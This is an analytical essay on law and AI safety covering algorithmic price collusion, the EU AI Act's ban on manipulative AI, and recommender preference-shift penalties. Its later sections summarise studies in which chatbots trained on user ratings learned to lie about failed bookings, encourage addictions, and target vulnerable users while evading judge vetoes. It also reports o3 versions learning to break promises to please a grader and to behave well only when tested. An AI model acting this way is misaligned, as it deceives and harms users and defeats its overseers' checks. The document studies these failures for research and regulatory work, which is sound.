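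Bichler and colleagues paired seven standard learning algorithms in every combination, in a market where the cheaper seller wins all the customers. After ten million periods, prices had become competitive in 20 of the 21 pairings that did not include an algorithm called UCB, but in only five of the seven that did. When both sellers used UCB, prices stayed near the maximum. UCB tries options whose payoff is still uncertain, and its guarantees rely on the assumption that demand does not respond to its own behaviour.

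The requirement may be stricter than necessary in many markets. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* proves that a class of simpler learners also reaches competitive prices in this standard model of price competition. In its experiments, high prices appeared only when every seller used the same version of certain algorithms, such as UCB, and disappeared as the number of sellers grew.

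Even with approved algorithms, high prices can arise in at least two ways. First, prices can be high while the algorithms are still learning. In Bichler and colleagues' market, sellers that observed only their own profits needed between 100,000 and ten million periods to settle, and 100,000 periods is 274 years at one price a day. Second, one compliant seller cannot make a market competitive. If its rival commits to a high price, its best response may be a fairly high price too. The compliant seller would pass an audit and the rival would fail, so the regulator has to audit both.

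Firms also have a reason not to comply. Language-model sellers earned more than the standard learners they faced, partly by exploiting those learners while they were still learning. A legal requirement might therefore be necessary. Hartline and colleagues discuss a proposal to make firms attach a monitoring program to any pricing algorithm, so that the two together have low regret. The program would work somewhat like a shield, but its guarantee would cover average profit over many rounds, not each price.

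### A different wrong

The audit changes what the law forbids from agreeing with a competitor to persistently failing to choose the most profitable price given what competitors charge. In effect, it requires a firm to set its prices as if competitors would not react, an order that Breyer thought no court could give.

The test would prohibit some conduct that is now lawful. The two petrol stations that never spoke would fail it if one could have profited from a price cut before the other responded. So would a seller that charged too much out of ignorance, since Hartline accepts that its prices can look the same as those of a seller deliberately leading the market to higher prices. The test's proponents answer that good algorithms are readily available and that a profit-seeking firm has no legitimate reason to use a bad one. This is persuasive for a large online retailer, but less so for a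 small shop that keeps its prices steady because its customers dislike changes.

The audit can also miss real agreements. If two sellers agree to divide a country between them, which is illegal in itself, each faces customers with nowhere else to go. The monopoly price is then each seller's best response, so both could pass with no regret. Sellers could also pass by agreeing to behave as though their costs were higher, as Hartline and colleagues acknowledge. Because the audit is based only on what happened in the market, an agreement that failed to raise prices would pass, although it would still violate price-fixing law. The audit can therefore supplement the ban on agreements but cannot replace it.

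A rule against any exchange of information between algorithms might seem closer to the existing law. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, prove that such a rule can conflict with competitive learning. Their simplest example has a learner choosing among three actions while conditions change halfway through:

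| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half | ½ | −1 | 0 |
| Second half | −1 | 1 | 0 |

No single action earns more than zero over the whole period. But a learner with no calibrated regret must use action 1 in the first half and switch to action 2 for at least half of the second half. It averages at least a quarter of a point per round, so its choices reflect useful information about its surroundings. The full proof replaces the changing conditions with another learner that adjusts gradually. It shows that in some games the two learners' actions become correlated in a way that benefits at least one of them, although neither sends a message.

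The result undermines treating correlated prices as proof of collusion, and it supports a test that permits correlation. But the games are worst cases, as Hartline and colleagues concede, and the information comes from the learners' own experience. The proof therefore does not justify competitors sharing confidential prices. Hartline and colleagues favour closer scrutiny of shared software suppliers and of systems that pool competitors' sensitive data.

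The strongest argument for the audit is that firms can know in advance what it requires. A designer can choose an algorithm with low regret and keep the necessary records, but cannot train an agent not to "agree" when courts have never said what agreement means between programs that do not communicate. In Kaplow's terms, the audit replaces a standard with a rule. Somebody must still judge which costs are plausible, and the 2025 paper leaves that to a case-by-case inquiry into what is reasonable in the market. The need for data also makes the rule less practical. Hartline and colleagues also mention using such tests as a safe harbour, which would protect firms that pass without making it illegal to fail. That seems a better first use, since a small firm with too few sales to pass would not be breaking the law.

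### Laws against pricing algorithms

Some legislators have instead restricted the algorithms themselves. San Francisco banned automated rent-setting in 2024. That year the US Justice Department sued RealPage, which supplies pricing software to landlords, alleging that it let them share confidential information and align their rents. In November 2025 the department proposed a settlement that would limit the company's use of such information. California and New York passed laws on pricing algorithms in 2025. A federal bill, the Preventing Algorithmic Collusion Act, went to the Senate Judiciary Committee in January 2025, and Hartline and colleagues still listed it as a proposal in July 2026.

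They describe the California and New York laws as complete bans, and object that a ban would also rule out algorithms that lower prices. The laws are narrower than that. California's covers algorithms that several businesses use and that draw on competitors' data, and New York's covers software that coordinates residential rents among landlords. A designer can check fairly easily whether a product pools data from competing landlords. But an agent that discovers from its own sales alone that high prices are profitable would probably fall outside both laws.

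## The EU ban on manipulative AI: from legal definition to penalty

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, bans harmful manipulation by AI systems in general, whereas the laws on pricing algorithms each cover one kind of product. The ban also covers systems that learned to manipulate without anyone intending it. It is in Article 5(1)(a) and has applied since 2 February 2025. Companies that break it face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

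The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* explain how the Commission reads the wording. The Commission published them in February 2025 and formally adopted them that July, according to BioDiritto's *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025). They do not cover the prohibitions that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, added with effect from 2 December 2026, according to *Guidelines for the application of the requirements of the Artificial Intelligence Act*, a web page by Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka.

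### The elements of the ban

The ban applies only if someone sells the AI system, puts it into service or uses it, which is usually easy to establish. The other elements must also all be present, and they require judgment.

The ban applies only if the system uses a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique. Subliminal techniques include images shown too briefly to notice. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information. The Act does not define "purposefully manipulative". The guidelines apply the term to techniques that are designed to influence people, or objectively aim to influence them, in a way that undermines their free choice. No person has to have intended this. The guidelines mention a system that picks up manipulative techniques from its training data, or learns them because they earn approval from the people who rate its answers. However, the guidelines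 exclude "merely incidental" manipulation if the provider has taken appropriate preventive measures, and they give no test for telling an incidental effect from a learned technique.

**Objective or effect.** The technique must have the objective or the effect of materially distorting behaviour. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* recounts that the original proposal covered only systems intended to modify behaviour, and that the final text added effect as an alternative. An agent with nothing resembling intent might escape the spoofing ban but can still fall under this one.

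**Impaired decision.** As in the EU's consumer directive, the distortion must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken. Authorities normally consider the average member of the affected group, but they may examine an individual case if the manipulation is highly personalised. Under the guidelines, an informed decision requires knowledge of the options, their risks and benefits, and the system's possible effects on the person's own behaviour. Few social media users know that much about their feeds, so this standard alone would make the ban very broad. However, the guidelines also call for a narrow reading and exclude lawful persuasion, which is open about its aims and leaves people able to judge for themselves.

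The distorted behaviour must cause **significant harm** or be reasonably likely to. The harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and the guidelines list considerations such as its severity, how long it lasts, whether it is reversible, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Under the guidelines, the effect on individuals should be significant in each case, whereas under US consumer law a trivial loss to a very large number of people can be enough.

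### What researchers mean by manipulation

An engineer needs something to measure for each element. In a paper that Ashton co-wrote, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, sort existing definitions of manipulation by four concepts:

- A system has an incentive to change people if doing so would increase its reward in training.
- It has intent if observers can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves some objective. This separates a systematic pattern from an accident.
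- Its influence is covert to the degree that people do not know how it is trying to change them.
- It harms people if they would have been better off on balance had it not acted.

Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, used the first three concepts to propose definitions for Parliament's draft of the Act. They would look for "purposefully manipulative" techniques in systems that earn reward by pursuing an outcome through highly covert actions. They recommended defining "subliminal" broadly, to cover influence that people are unlikely to notice, to understand, or to recognise in their own decisions and beliefs. The Commission's guidelines use very similar wording.

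| Legal element | Closest research concept | Possible measurement | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subliminal technique | Covertness | Ask users what influence they noticed | Users may be mistaken, and the question itself may prompt a "yes" |
| Purposefully manipulative technique | Incentive and intent | Change the environment and see whether the agent adapts to keep its influence | An incentive does not prove that the agent acts on it |
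| Deceptive technique | A false or misleading impression | Compare claims with the facts | True statements can also mislead |
| Objective of distorting behaviour | Intent | Same test as for purposeful manipulation | Researchers disagree about what counts as planning |
| Effect of distorting behaviour | Comparison with what would have happened otherwise | Simulate the same user without the agent | Somebody must choose the comparison |
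| Impaired informed decision | Covertness, in part | Test what users understood | People may notice pressure and still be unable to resist it |
| Significant harm | Harm | Compare how well off the person is with and without the agent | How much harm is significant |

The impaired decision is the worst fit. Franklin and colleagues define an informed decision as one made with comprehension, accurate information, an understanding of the AI's influence and no manipulation. The last condition makes the definition circular if impaired decisions are used to detect manipulation. Testing for covertness instead would miss some cases, because a guilt trip can be manipulative even if its target recognises it.

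Franklin and colleagues also wanted the ban to cover changes in people's preferences, not just their behaviour. A system might change what someone wants now and so cause harmful behaviour much later, when the connection is hard to prove. The final text still refers only to behaviour, although the guidelines include effects on how people form opinions and beliefs.

### Estimating what users want

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, had already tried to penalize recommender systems for changing users' preferences. These systems choose the posts, videos or products that a user sees. A recommender trained with reinforcement learning for long-term engagement can increase that engagement by making its users easier to please, for example by shifting them towards tastes that it can satisfy reliably.

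In their model, a list of numbers uₜ represents the user's preferences at step t, and a similar list xₜ represents the item the user picks. Engagement is the product xₜ · uₜ, which is high when the item suits the preferences. The preferences are hidden, so the program has to infer them from choices:

1. The researchers assume a choice model. If P(x) is an item's share of what the recommender shows, the probability that the user picks it is proportional to P(x) × e^(β x·u). A higher β means that the user picks favourites more consistently.
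2. They train a neural network on records of what users saw and picked. The network outputs a probability distribution over each user's next preferences, the choice model converts it into a prediction of the next pick, and training brings these predictions closer to the real picks.
3. To test a new recommender, the program simulates a pick, adds it to the user's history, predicts the next preferences and repeats.

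Another network estimates the user's initial preferences from their later choices. The program can then simulate how the same user would have developed with a different recommender.

### From a safe baseline to a penalty

Carroll and colleagues name a few preference shifts that they consider fairly safe and penalise departures from them, rather than defining which shifts are bad. One baseline is the user's initial preferences, u₀. The other is what they call natural preference shifts, which are how preferences would develop if recommendations were random. Ideally, they would compare users with people who had access to all content, could take it all in and fully controlled how their own preferences developed. No such people exist, so they use random recommendations instead.

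The distance between the actual preferences and a safe baseline is

D = Σₜ E[ xₜ · uₜ − xₜ · uₜ^safe ]

This is the extra engagement that the user's picks produce because the preferences moved away from the baseline. Let E be total engagement, and let E₀ and Eₙ be the engagement that the same picks would have produced under the initial and the natural preferences. With weights ν₁ and ν₂ on the two distances, the recommender maximises

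E − ν₁(E − E₀) − ν₂(E − Eₙ) = (1 − ν₁ − ν₂)E + ν₁E₀ + ν₂Eₙ

If both weights are one third, the three kinds of engagement count equally, as they did in the experiments. The recommender then does best with items that would please the user as they are, as they were and as they would have become. (The pseudocode in the paper's appendix adds D instead of subtracting it. This is probably a misprint, but an engineer who copied it would reward the shifts.)

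### What the simulations found

The researchers tested the method on simulated users, because nobody can check an estimate of a real person's hidden preferences. Each preference was a direction on a circle, and engagement was the cosine of the angle between the preference and the item. Users' preferences started at around 130°. Users picked items most consistently when their preferences were near 270° and, to a lesser degree, near 80°, so a recommender could get the most engagement at 270°. Preferences drifted towards 80° under random recommendations, but the recommender trained for long-term engagement drove them towards 270°.

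If the system has moved a user's preference to 270° and serves an item at 270°, engagement is 1, but the item scores −0.77 under the initial preference of 130° and −0.98 under a natural preference of 80°, for a total of −0.75. If the user had stayed at 130° and picked an item at 130°, the total would be 1 + 1 + 0.64 = 2.64.

The table shows totals over a simulated user's history. The "next pick" recommenders considered only immediate engagement.

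| Recommender | Engagement (E) | Under initial preferences (E₀) | Under natural preferences (Eₙ) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next pick, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Next pick, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but engagement with the long-term recommender fell by about 30%, to below the level of the unpenalised recommender that optimised only for the next pick. A drop of that size would matter to a company that earns money from engagement. The penalised recommenders achieved a higher sum partly because they were trained to maximise it. Plots of the users' preferences are better evidence, and they show that these preferences stayed closer to both baselines.

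In these runs the program used an exact model of how the simulated users changed. When the researchers trained the long-term recommender on the learned user model instead, the penalty still raised the true sum from 3.36 to 15.52. But the learned model's estimate of the unpenalised recommender's sum was 7.17, more than twice the true figure, while its estimate for the penalised one was nearly right. The estimates still ranked the two recommenders correctly, which is enough for a designer choosing between them, but a regulator applying a fixed threshold to the estimates could have passed the recommender that shifted its users most.

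Carroll and colleagues concede that they designed the simulation so that a long-term recommender would act on its incentive to shift preferences, and that real users are more complicated.

### Removing the incentive to influence

Even with a penalty, an agent still gains from changing the user if the reward for doing so exceeds the penalty. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, try to remove the gain. They divide the agent's environment into an ordinary part and a "delicate" part, where it is hard to specify what one wants and deliberate influence can easily do damage. Their main example is a user's preferences. Another is the market price of an asset, because deliberately influencing it may be illegal.

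The agent then learns from a modified return:

the return from action a, calculated as if the delicate state had developed as it would have after a default action

The calculation fixes the delicate state in advance, so the agent cannot raise its score by changing that state. The designer can fix the state by simulating a trusted policy, using a rule for how the state usually develops, or freezing it at its present value.

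In the paper's illustration, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns 1 point and a short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. Under the path-specific objective, the agent calculates its return as if the person were still standing there, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short path and has no incentive to rescue them.

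The method also assumes that side effects on the delicate state are unlikely to be bad when the agent isn't aiming at them. Farquhar and colleagues call this assumption stability. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people cope with influences from many directions. But they also note that the assumption could fail, because the content a user finds most interesting might be what radicalises them.

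Their own simulation was unstable in this way. Its users became more interested in whatever they saw. Path-specific objectives slowed the drift in preferences with little loss of accuracy, but did not stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift.

Designers also face practical difficulties. They have to draw a causal diagram of the user and observe at least part of the user's mental state. They usually have to rely on a simulator too, because experiments alone cannot identify the necessary effects over more than one step.

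The method removes something like what Article 5(1)(a) calls an "objective" of distorting behaviour, but it can leave the "effect". A provider that used it and also tested for remaining drift could argue that any manipulation was incidental and that it had taken preventive measures. That argument would be weaker if the provider had skipped the tests.

### A stop-smoking app, a political feed and a false claim of scarcity

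Suppose somebody installs an app to stop smoking. Their interest in its exercises rises from 0.2 to 0.9 on some scale, and would have stayed at 0.2 with random content. Under Carroll and colleagues' objective with equal weights, each exercise the user picks is worth (0.9 + 0.2 + 0.2) / 3, or about 0.43, so the penalty removes about half its value. Now suppose a feed slowly hardens somebody's political views, and their interest in hardline posts also rises from 0.2 to 0.9. Each of those posts is also worth about 0.43, so the formula does not distinguish between recovery from an addiction and political hardening.

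The law would probably distinguish them. The guidelines give the example of a chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. The Commission considers significant harm unlikely because the discomfort is temporary and the health benefit outweighs it. The guidelines even accept subliminal language lessons if the system discloses them and the user freely consents.

A designer could copy this by adding "changes the user asked for" to the list of safe shifts, which Carroll and colleagues never meant to be complete. But the operator of the political feed could say that its users asked for hardline posts by clicking on them. Somebody must decide which requests express what a person wants on reflection. Carroll and colleagues' estimates cannot settle that, because they infer preferences from momentary choices, which can conflict with what the person wants on reflection, as when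 a smoker who wants to quit has a cigarette.

The path-specific objective has a similar problem with the app. If the designer marks cravings as delicate, the app gets no reward for reducing them and loses its main incentive to help. The designer therefore has to make the legal distinction by hand, treating cravings as open to influence in the app and political views as delicate in the feed.

Both methods would partly help with the feed. A penalty based on random recommendations would discourage the recommender from hardening users' opinions if those opinions would not have hardened anyway. A path-specific objective would stop the recommender from gaining by hardening opinions, but they would still drift if hardline posts were also the most interesting. It is less clear that the feed breaks the law. Under the guidelines, personalised recommendations count as persuasion if the algorithm is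 transparent and users have control over it. A hardened opinion is not in itself physical, psychological or financial harm, and most of the guidelines' political examples involve extremism or violence.

The third case is a shop's sales agent that tells a customer "only two jackets left" when there are 500 in the warehouse. This is plainly a deceptive technique, but a preference-shift penalty is poorly suited to it because the lie changes only what the customer believes about the stock. They may have wanted the jacket all along. Carroll and colleagues' choice model attributes every choice to preferences and to what is on offer, so the hurried purchase might register as a stronger liking for jackets, or as no shift at all. A path-specific objective could treat beliefs about stock as delicate. The agent would then gain nothing from the lie, but also nothing from truthfully warning that stock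 is low.

Checking the claim against the inventory is simpler and more reliable than either method. Article 5(1)(a) may not apply, because buying a jacket a day early is unlikely to cause significant harm. Consumer law does not require significant harm, so it is the more natural basis for a case against the shop.

### Choosing the baseline

Both methods compare the user with someone the agent did not influence, but there is no neutral way to decide who that is. Advertising, friends and earlier recommenders have already shaped the user's initial preferences. Treating those preferences as the standard also penalises a news service for changing its readers' preferences by informing them.

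Random recommendations also influence users, and a platform can change what they contain. Carroll and colleagues' random recommender reflects the mix of available content, so whoever uploads the most helps to decide which preferences count as natural. If most new posts are hardline, a random feed will be mostly hardline. The "natural" shift in users' preferences may then move in the same direction, which would shrink the penalty for making users more hardline.

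The ideal of a fully informed user in control of their own development avoids this problem, but nobody can observe such a user. People also disagree about what that user would want, and about whether influence from a parent, a preacher or an advertiser would leave them in control. Farquhar and colleagues accept that deciding what is delicate is ethically complicated. The phrase "preferences free of undue influence" also has open texture.

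Designers still have good reasons to use a baseline. Training a recommender only on engagement implicitly sets the penalty for changing preferences at zero. Carroll and colleagues argue that a rough positive penalty is better, and that a designer who is unsure of the right baseline can combine several. The law also requires a comparison, because a court cannot find that people took a decision they "would not have otherwise taken" without some view of what they would have done. If the baseline is in a designer's files, others can at least inspect and challenge it.

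Some conclusions also hold whichever baseline one prefers. In Carroll and colleagues' main simulation, the unpenalised long-term recommender scored worse than its short-term counterpart under both the initial-preference and natural-preference baselines.

This defence works better for testing a recommender than for training one. If a test before release flags the stop-smoking app, a reviewer can look at what the app does and clear it. A penalty during training pushes the app towards exercises that change its users less, so no reviewer sees the version that would have helped them more.

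## A manipulative chatbot: filtering training data with a model that judges harm

A penalty for shifting people's preferences requires someone to choose a baseline. A developer could instead use a veto, asking a language model which conversations are harmful and leaving those out of the training data, which requires no formula for manipulation. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested this veto on chatbots that learned from users' ratings. Two of the researchers, Carroll and Dragan, had earlier worked on the preference-shift penalty.

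### Training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down

User ratings attract companies because they cost nothing and reflect what customers like. To see what a chatbot learns from them, the researchers took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that its developer had already trained to avoid harmful replies, and repeated these steps:

1. The current model holds thousands of conversations with simulated users.
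2. A second language model rates the replies from 1 to 10, as the user would.
3. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations count as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down.
4. A method called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization makes replies like the first group more likely and replies like the second less likely.

They did this separately for four kinds of task. The last two columns give the average rating from simulated users.

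| Task | What users rewarded | What the model learned | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy-talk | Support for an urge to drink, gamble, steal or hit someone | To encourage the urge | 4.30 | 8.61 |
| Booking-assistance | Not hearing that a booking had failed | To claim success, or to talk users out of booking | 2.91 | 8.28 |
| Action-advice | A pleasant experience after trying something risky | To leave out the risks and nudge users into it | 8.35 | 9.50 |
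| Political-questions | Agreement with their ideology | To agree emphatically, even about political violence | 6.76 | 9.62 |

The original model behaved well except in some action-advice conversations. Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds of training and then became more extreme. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem asked about selling medication from work. The trained model praised the plan and explained how to keep colleagues from noticing.

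The habit could also spread between tasks. The model trained on action-advice earned an average of 7.68 in booking-assistance, a task it had not been trained on, because it had started lying about bookings too.

### Singling out vulnerable users

Most people who ask a chatbot for help with an addiction do not want encouragement to continue. The researchers therefore mixed two kinds of simulated therapy user. One kind rewarded the chatbot for endorsing a harmful urge, and the other for advising against it. The chatbot also saw notes describing each user of the first kind as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and each user of the second kind as independent.

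Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful replies, the model learned to recognise those users and treated everyone else normally. The researchers showed this with two versions of a restaurant owner who had shouted at his staff and wife. The model offered to explore the causes of his anger when the notes described him as receptive to feedback. When they said he believed the chatbot was infallible, it called his staff and family weak and told him to assert his dominance.

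The ratings show why training favours this. The original model earned 4.30 from vulnerable users and 6.79 from the others, while a model trained only on vulnerable users earned 8.61 and 1.42. If 2% of users are vulnerable, the average ratings are:

- helpful to everyone: 0.02 × 4.30 + 0.98 × 6.79 = 6.74
- harmful to everyone: 0.02 × 8.61 + 0.98 × 1.42 = 1.56
- harmful only to the vulnerable: 0.02 × 8.61 + 0.98 × 6.79 = 6.83

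Targeting earns the most, but it beats helping everyone by less than a tenth of a point, so a developer who watched only the average would hardly notice the gain. In a post also titled *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, the researchers suggest that the number of vulnerable users in the data matters more than their share. A large company could have plenty of them even if they made up well below 2% of its users.

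The model can also learn to target vulnerable users through a clue unrelated to their character. In another experiment, half the users were vulnerable and differed from the rest only in preferring red to blue, and the model learned to target them even faster. It made more mistakes when the opening messages were identical and it had to judge from users' replies, behaving harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of conversations with the others.

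### Four vetoes

The judge was GPT-4o-mini, a different and more capable model than the chatbot. The researchers tried four kinds of veto:

- A plain prompt asked whether the chatbot's replies were harmful, problematic and inappropriate.
- A constitution-like prompt listed dozens of principles. Replies should, for example, avoid unlawful or deceptive content and not engage in manipulative activities.
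- A five-point scale asked how harmful the replies were. The researchers removed any conversation with an expected score above 2, which was roughly the level of the untrained model in therapy-talk.
- The last veto used the plain prompt but added rejected replies to the thumbs-down examples, so that training pushed the model away from them.

The vetoes often reduced harm, but none was clearly best. The separate benefits of the five-point scale and negative examples did not add up when the two were combined.

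| Task | What the judge caught | Result of training with vetoes |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-talk | Most harmful conversations | The model still encouraged harmful urges, and the vetoed share rose to almost 100% |
| Political-questions | Most harmful conversations, nearly all from one of four ideological groups | The model still flattered users with extreme views |
| Booking-assistance | False claims of success | The model stopped lying and steered users away from booking |
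| Action-advice | Few of the subtler nudges | The model nudged users less but did not stop |

The booking result is the most instructive for encoding a legal prohibition. In one example, a user wants a weekend pass to a film festival but worries that the subtitles will be tiring, and the ticket system returns an error. The original model mentioned a technical problem. After training on ratings, it invented a $50 pass and offered to book it. After training with a veto, it agreed that subtitles can be tiring and suggested starting with a shorter film. That reply contains no plainly false statement, but it hides the error and exploits the user's doubt.

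The judge's input included the error, and its prompt explained that the user could not see it and that hiding an error was an example of deception. But the prompt asked a general question about harm. When the researchers measured the results, they used GPT-4o-mini again, this time asking specifically whether the chatbot was nudging the user not to book, and it could identify the behaviour. The veto therefore failed partly because nobody had thought to ask that question in advance. A designer can add the question once the behaviour has appeared, but the next round of training may produce a different behaviour.

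The set-up may have encouraged this evasion. The error messages often told the chatbot not to suggest buying tickets after an error, and its general instructions said that users would not learn of an error unless it mentioned one. Talking users out of a purchase is one way to comply with both. Still, the original model had the same instructions and usually behaved properly, so training caused the change.

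### What remains after a veto

The vetoes failed in booking-assistance and action-advice, where the judge overlooked the harmful conduct. A veto also removes only what the judge recognises, so training then favours whatever rewarded conduct is left.

In therapy-talk and political-questions, the judge recognised most of the harm, but the model still learned it. The post's explanation is that slightly worse replies still earned higher ratings than slightly better ones among the conversations that passed the filter, and the model extended this pattern to replies the judge would have objected to. Removing every harmful example is therefore not enough if slightly worse replies are still rated higher in the harmless ones.

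Even a few misses by the judge can cause the first kind of failure. Suppose a chatbot produces 1,000 conversations, of which 100 are harmful, and the judge removes 90 of those and no harmless ones. Only about 1% of the remaining 910 are harmful. But if users rate the harmful ones above all others, the ten that the judge missed are all among the 57 conversations in the best-rated sixteenth, so 18% of the positive examples are harmful. The next version of the chatbot will probably behave worse. Once 400 conversations in 1,000 are harmful, the judge misses 40 and leaves 640 in total, so the harmful ones make up the entire best-rated sixteenth.

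If users rate harmful replies no higher than honest ones, the same judge leaves about 1% of harmful replies among the positive examples, and nothing causes that share to grow. The damage done by the harmful replies a veto misses therefore depends largely on how much reward honest conduct receives. If the booking system usually worked, an honest confirmation would please most users and a lie would gain little. In the experiment the system always failed, so an honest reply always had to give the user bad news.

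The damage should also be mild where the forbidden conduct, such as making a claim about stock that contradicts the inventory, has a sharp boundary that the judge can check completely. It should be severe where harm comes in degrees, close substitutes are available and the judge's mistakes follow a pattern that training can find. Manipulation meets all three conditions, and so does much of the conduct that vague laws prohibit, because a judge will recognise the core cases most reliably and training will push the agent towards borderline ones.

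The substitute can still be an improvement. A traveller who believes a false confirmation may arrive at a hotel with no room, while one who has been talked out of the trip stays at home. But the first traveller finds out that the confirmation was false, as Williams and colleagues point out, and the second may never learn why the chatbot was so discouraging.

### Safety data and better scores

The researchers also tried mixing standard safety examples into every round of training, on the theory that these would keep the model from exploring harmful replies. This helped little, even when such examples made up 75% of the data. It did improve the model's scores on public safety tests:

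| Model | Shift in accuracy when users hint at an answer | Prompts with at least one toxic completion in 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 14 points | 12% |
| Therapy-talk, all users vulnerable | 21 points | 18% |
| Therapy-talk, 2% of users vulnerable | 13 points | 10% |
| Therapy-talk with safety data | 6 points | 4% |

By these measures, the model trained with safety data looks safer than the original, although it still encouraged harmful behaviour in therapy conversations. The model that targeted 2% of users looks almost the same as the original, because the tests contain no sign of a vulnerable user. Detecting the problem requires conversations like those in the training data, and usually only the developer has such conversations.

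Reading the model's reasoning did not reliably expose the problem either. The researchers asked trained models to think in a private scratchpad before replying. Most justified the harmful advice as being for the user's own good, so an investigator looking for an intent to deceive would find an apparent wish to help. In the booking task, the scratchpad of a model trained with a veto contained a plan to offer "alternative suggestions" and no mention of the error.

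### How far the results carry

All the users were simulated, and some of the simulations were unrealistic. The booking tool never worked, and users who tried something dangerous always enjoyed it. Williams and colleagues reply that they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge, not to measure how often it does, and that the 2% result requires only a few real users who reward bad advice. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which models learned to mislead real people rating their answers, though on factual and coding questions with less at stake.

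The experiments used small models from 2024. Harmful behaviour also emerged in three sizes of Gemma 2, with up to 27 billion parameters, but the chatbots and the judge were all far weaker than today's models. A current judge would probably notice a chatbot hiding a booking error, but a current chatbot would also be better at finding replies that please users and pass inspection. A stronger judge therefore helps only if it improves faster than the model it filters. The conversations lasted one or two exchanges. Training on conversations of up to ten exchanges was too unstable to make the behaviour noticeably worse, but better training methods could change that.

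Researchers have since tried signals that target dishonesty more directly. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) cites methods from 2025 that reward a model for avoiding deception or have it monitor itself, and extends the problem to persuasion that distorts or coerces. That extension matters here because a model rewarded only for avoiding deception can still pressure people with true statements. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) is about measuring and detecting manipulation aimed at vulnerable users.

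### Learning to side with the grader

Using a judge in training can also teach the model to pursue a favorable verdict. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, a late version returned 4 when a user asked for a random odd number and a stray block of data indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers.

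A model that obeys its grader and a model that does what its developers want behave identically whenever the grader and developers agree. To tell these models apart, the researchers trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing a task by any means and OpenAI leaders who wanted honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. Each copy then received a coding task that it could not finish without a restricted tool, and it had to promise a supervisor not to use that tool.

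| Version of o3 | Broke the promise if the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise if the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Late in training, the model's honesty depended mostly on what it believed the grader wanted. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), found a similar upward trend for trivial choices of coding style. A model that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests also sided with the grader more than the unmodified model did. Its average difference was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

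One of the authorities Højmark and colleagues set against the grader was a fictional EU law on coding style. They chose it as a control because they expected it to matter least to a model writing code, so the experiment is weak evidence about how models treat real prohibitions. The results also come from unreleased model versions without safety training, and the strength of the trend varied between tasks. Still, the results show that reinforcement learning can make a model more responsive to its grader without making it equally responsive to anyone else.

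### A legal classifier in training or in reserve

Suppose a firm trains a sales agent with a classifier that detects breaches of the EU's ban on manipulative AI. The agent may drift towards conduct that the classifier misses, as the booking agent did. Højmark and colleagues' results suggest that it may also learn to satisfy the classifier instead of the law. Such an agent would behave like one that had learned to obey the law as long as the classifier was right and the agent expected to be checked. Its behaviour would differ in doubtful cases, where the classifier is least reliable, and wherever the agent concluded that nobody was checking.

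The firm could instead keep the classifier out of training and use it only to test the finished agent. The classifier's error rate would then stay closer to the one its developers measured, because the agent would not have learned to exploit its mistakes. The therapy-talk experiment supports this. The judge failed as a filter on training data, but it still flagged most of the harmful conversations, and a veto rate near 100% should have alarmed any developer who saw it. Vetoing replies before users saw them would therefore also have blocked most of the harm in that task.

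A reserved classifier would also have missed the discouraging booking agent, as the veto did, because holding it back for testing does not make it better at detecting harm. It also loses its independence if the firm keeps retraining the agent until it passes. If the test wrongly passes a harmful agent one time in ten, and the firm submits ten harmful versions, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, assuming independent errors. An agent that has learned to score well with graders may also detect the test and behave well only while being tested.

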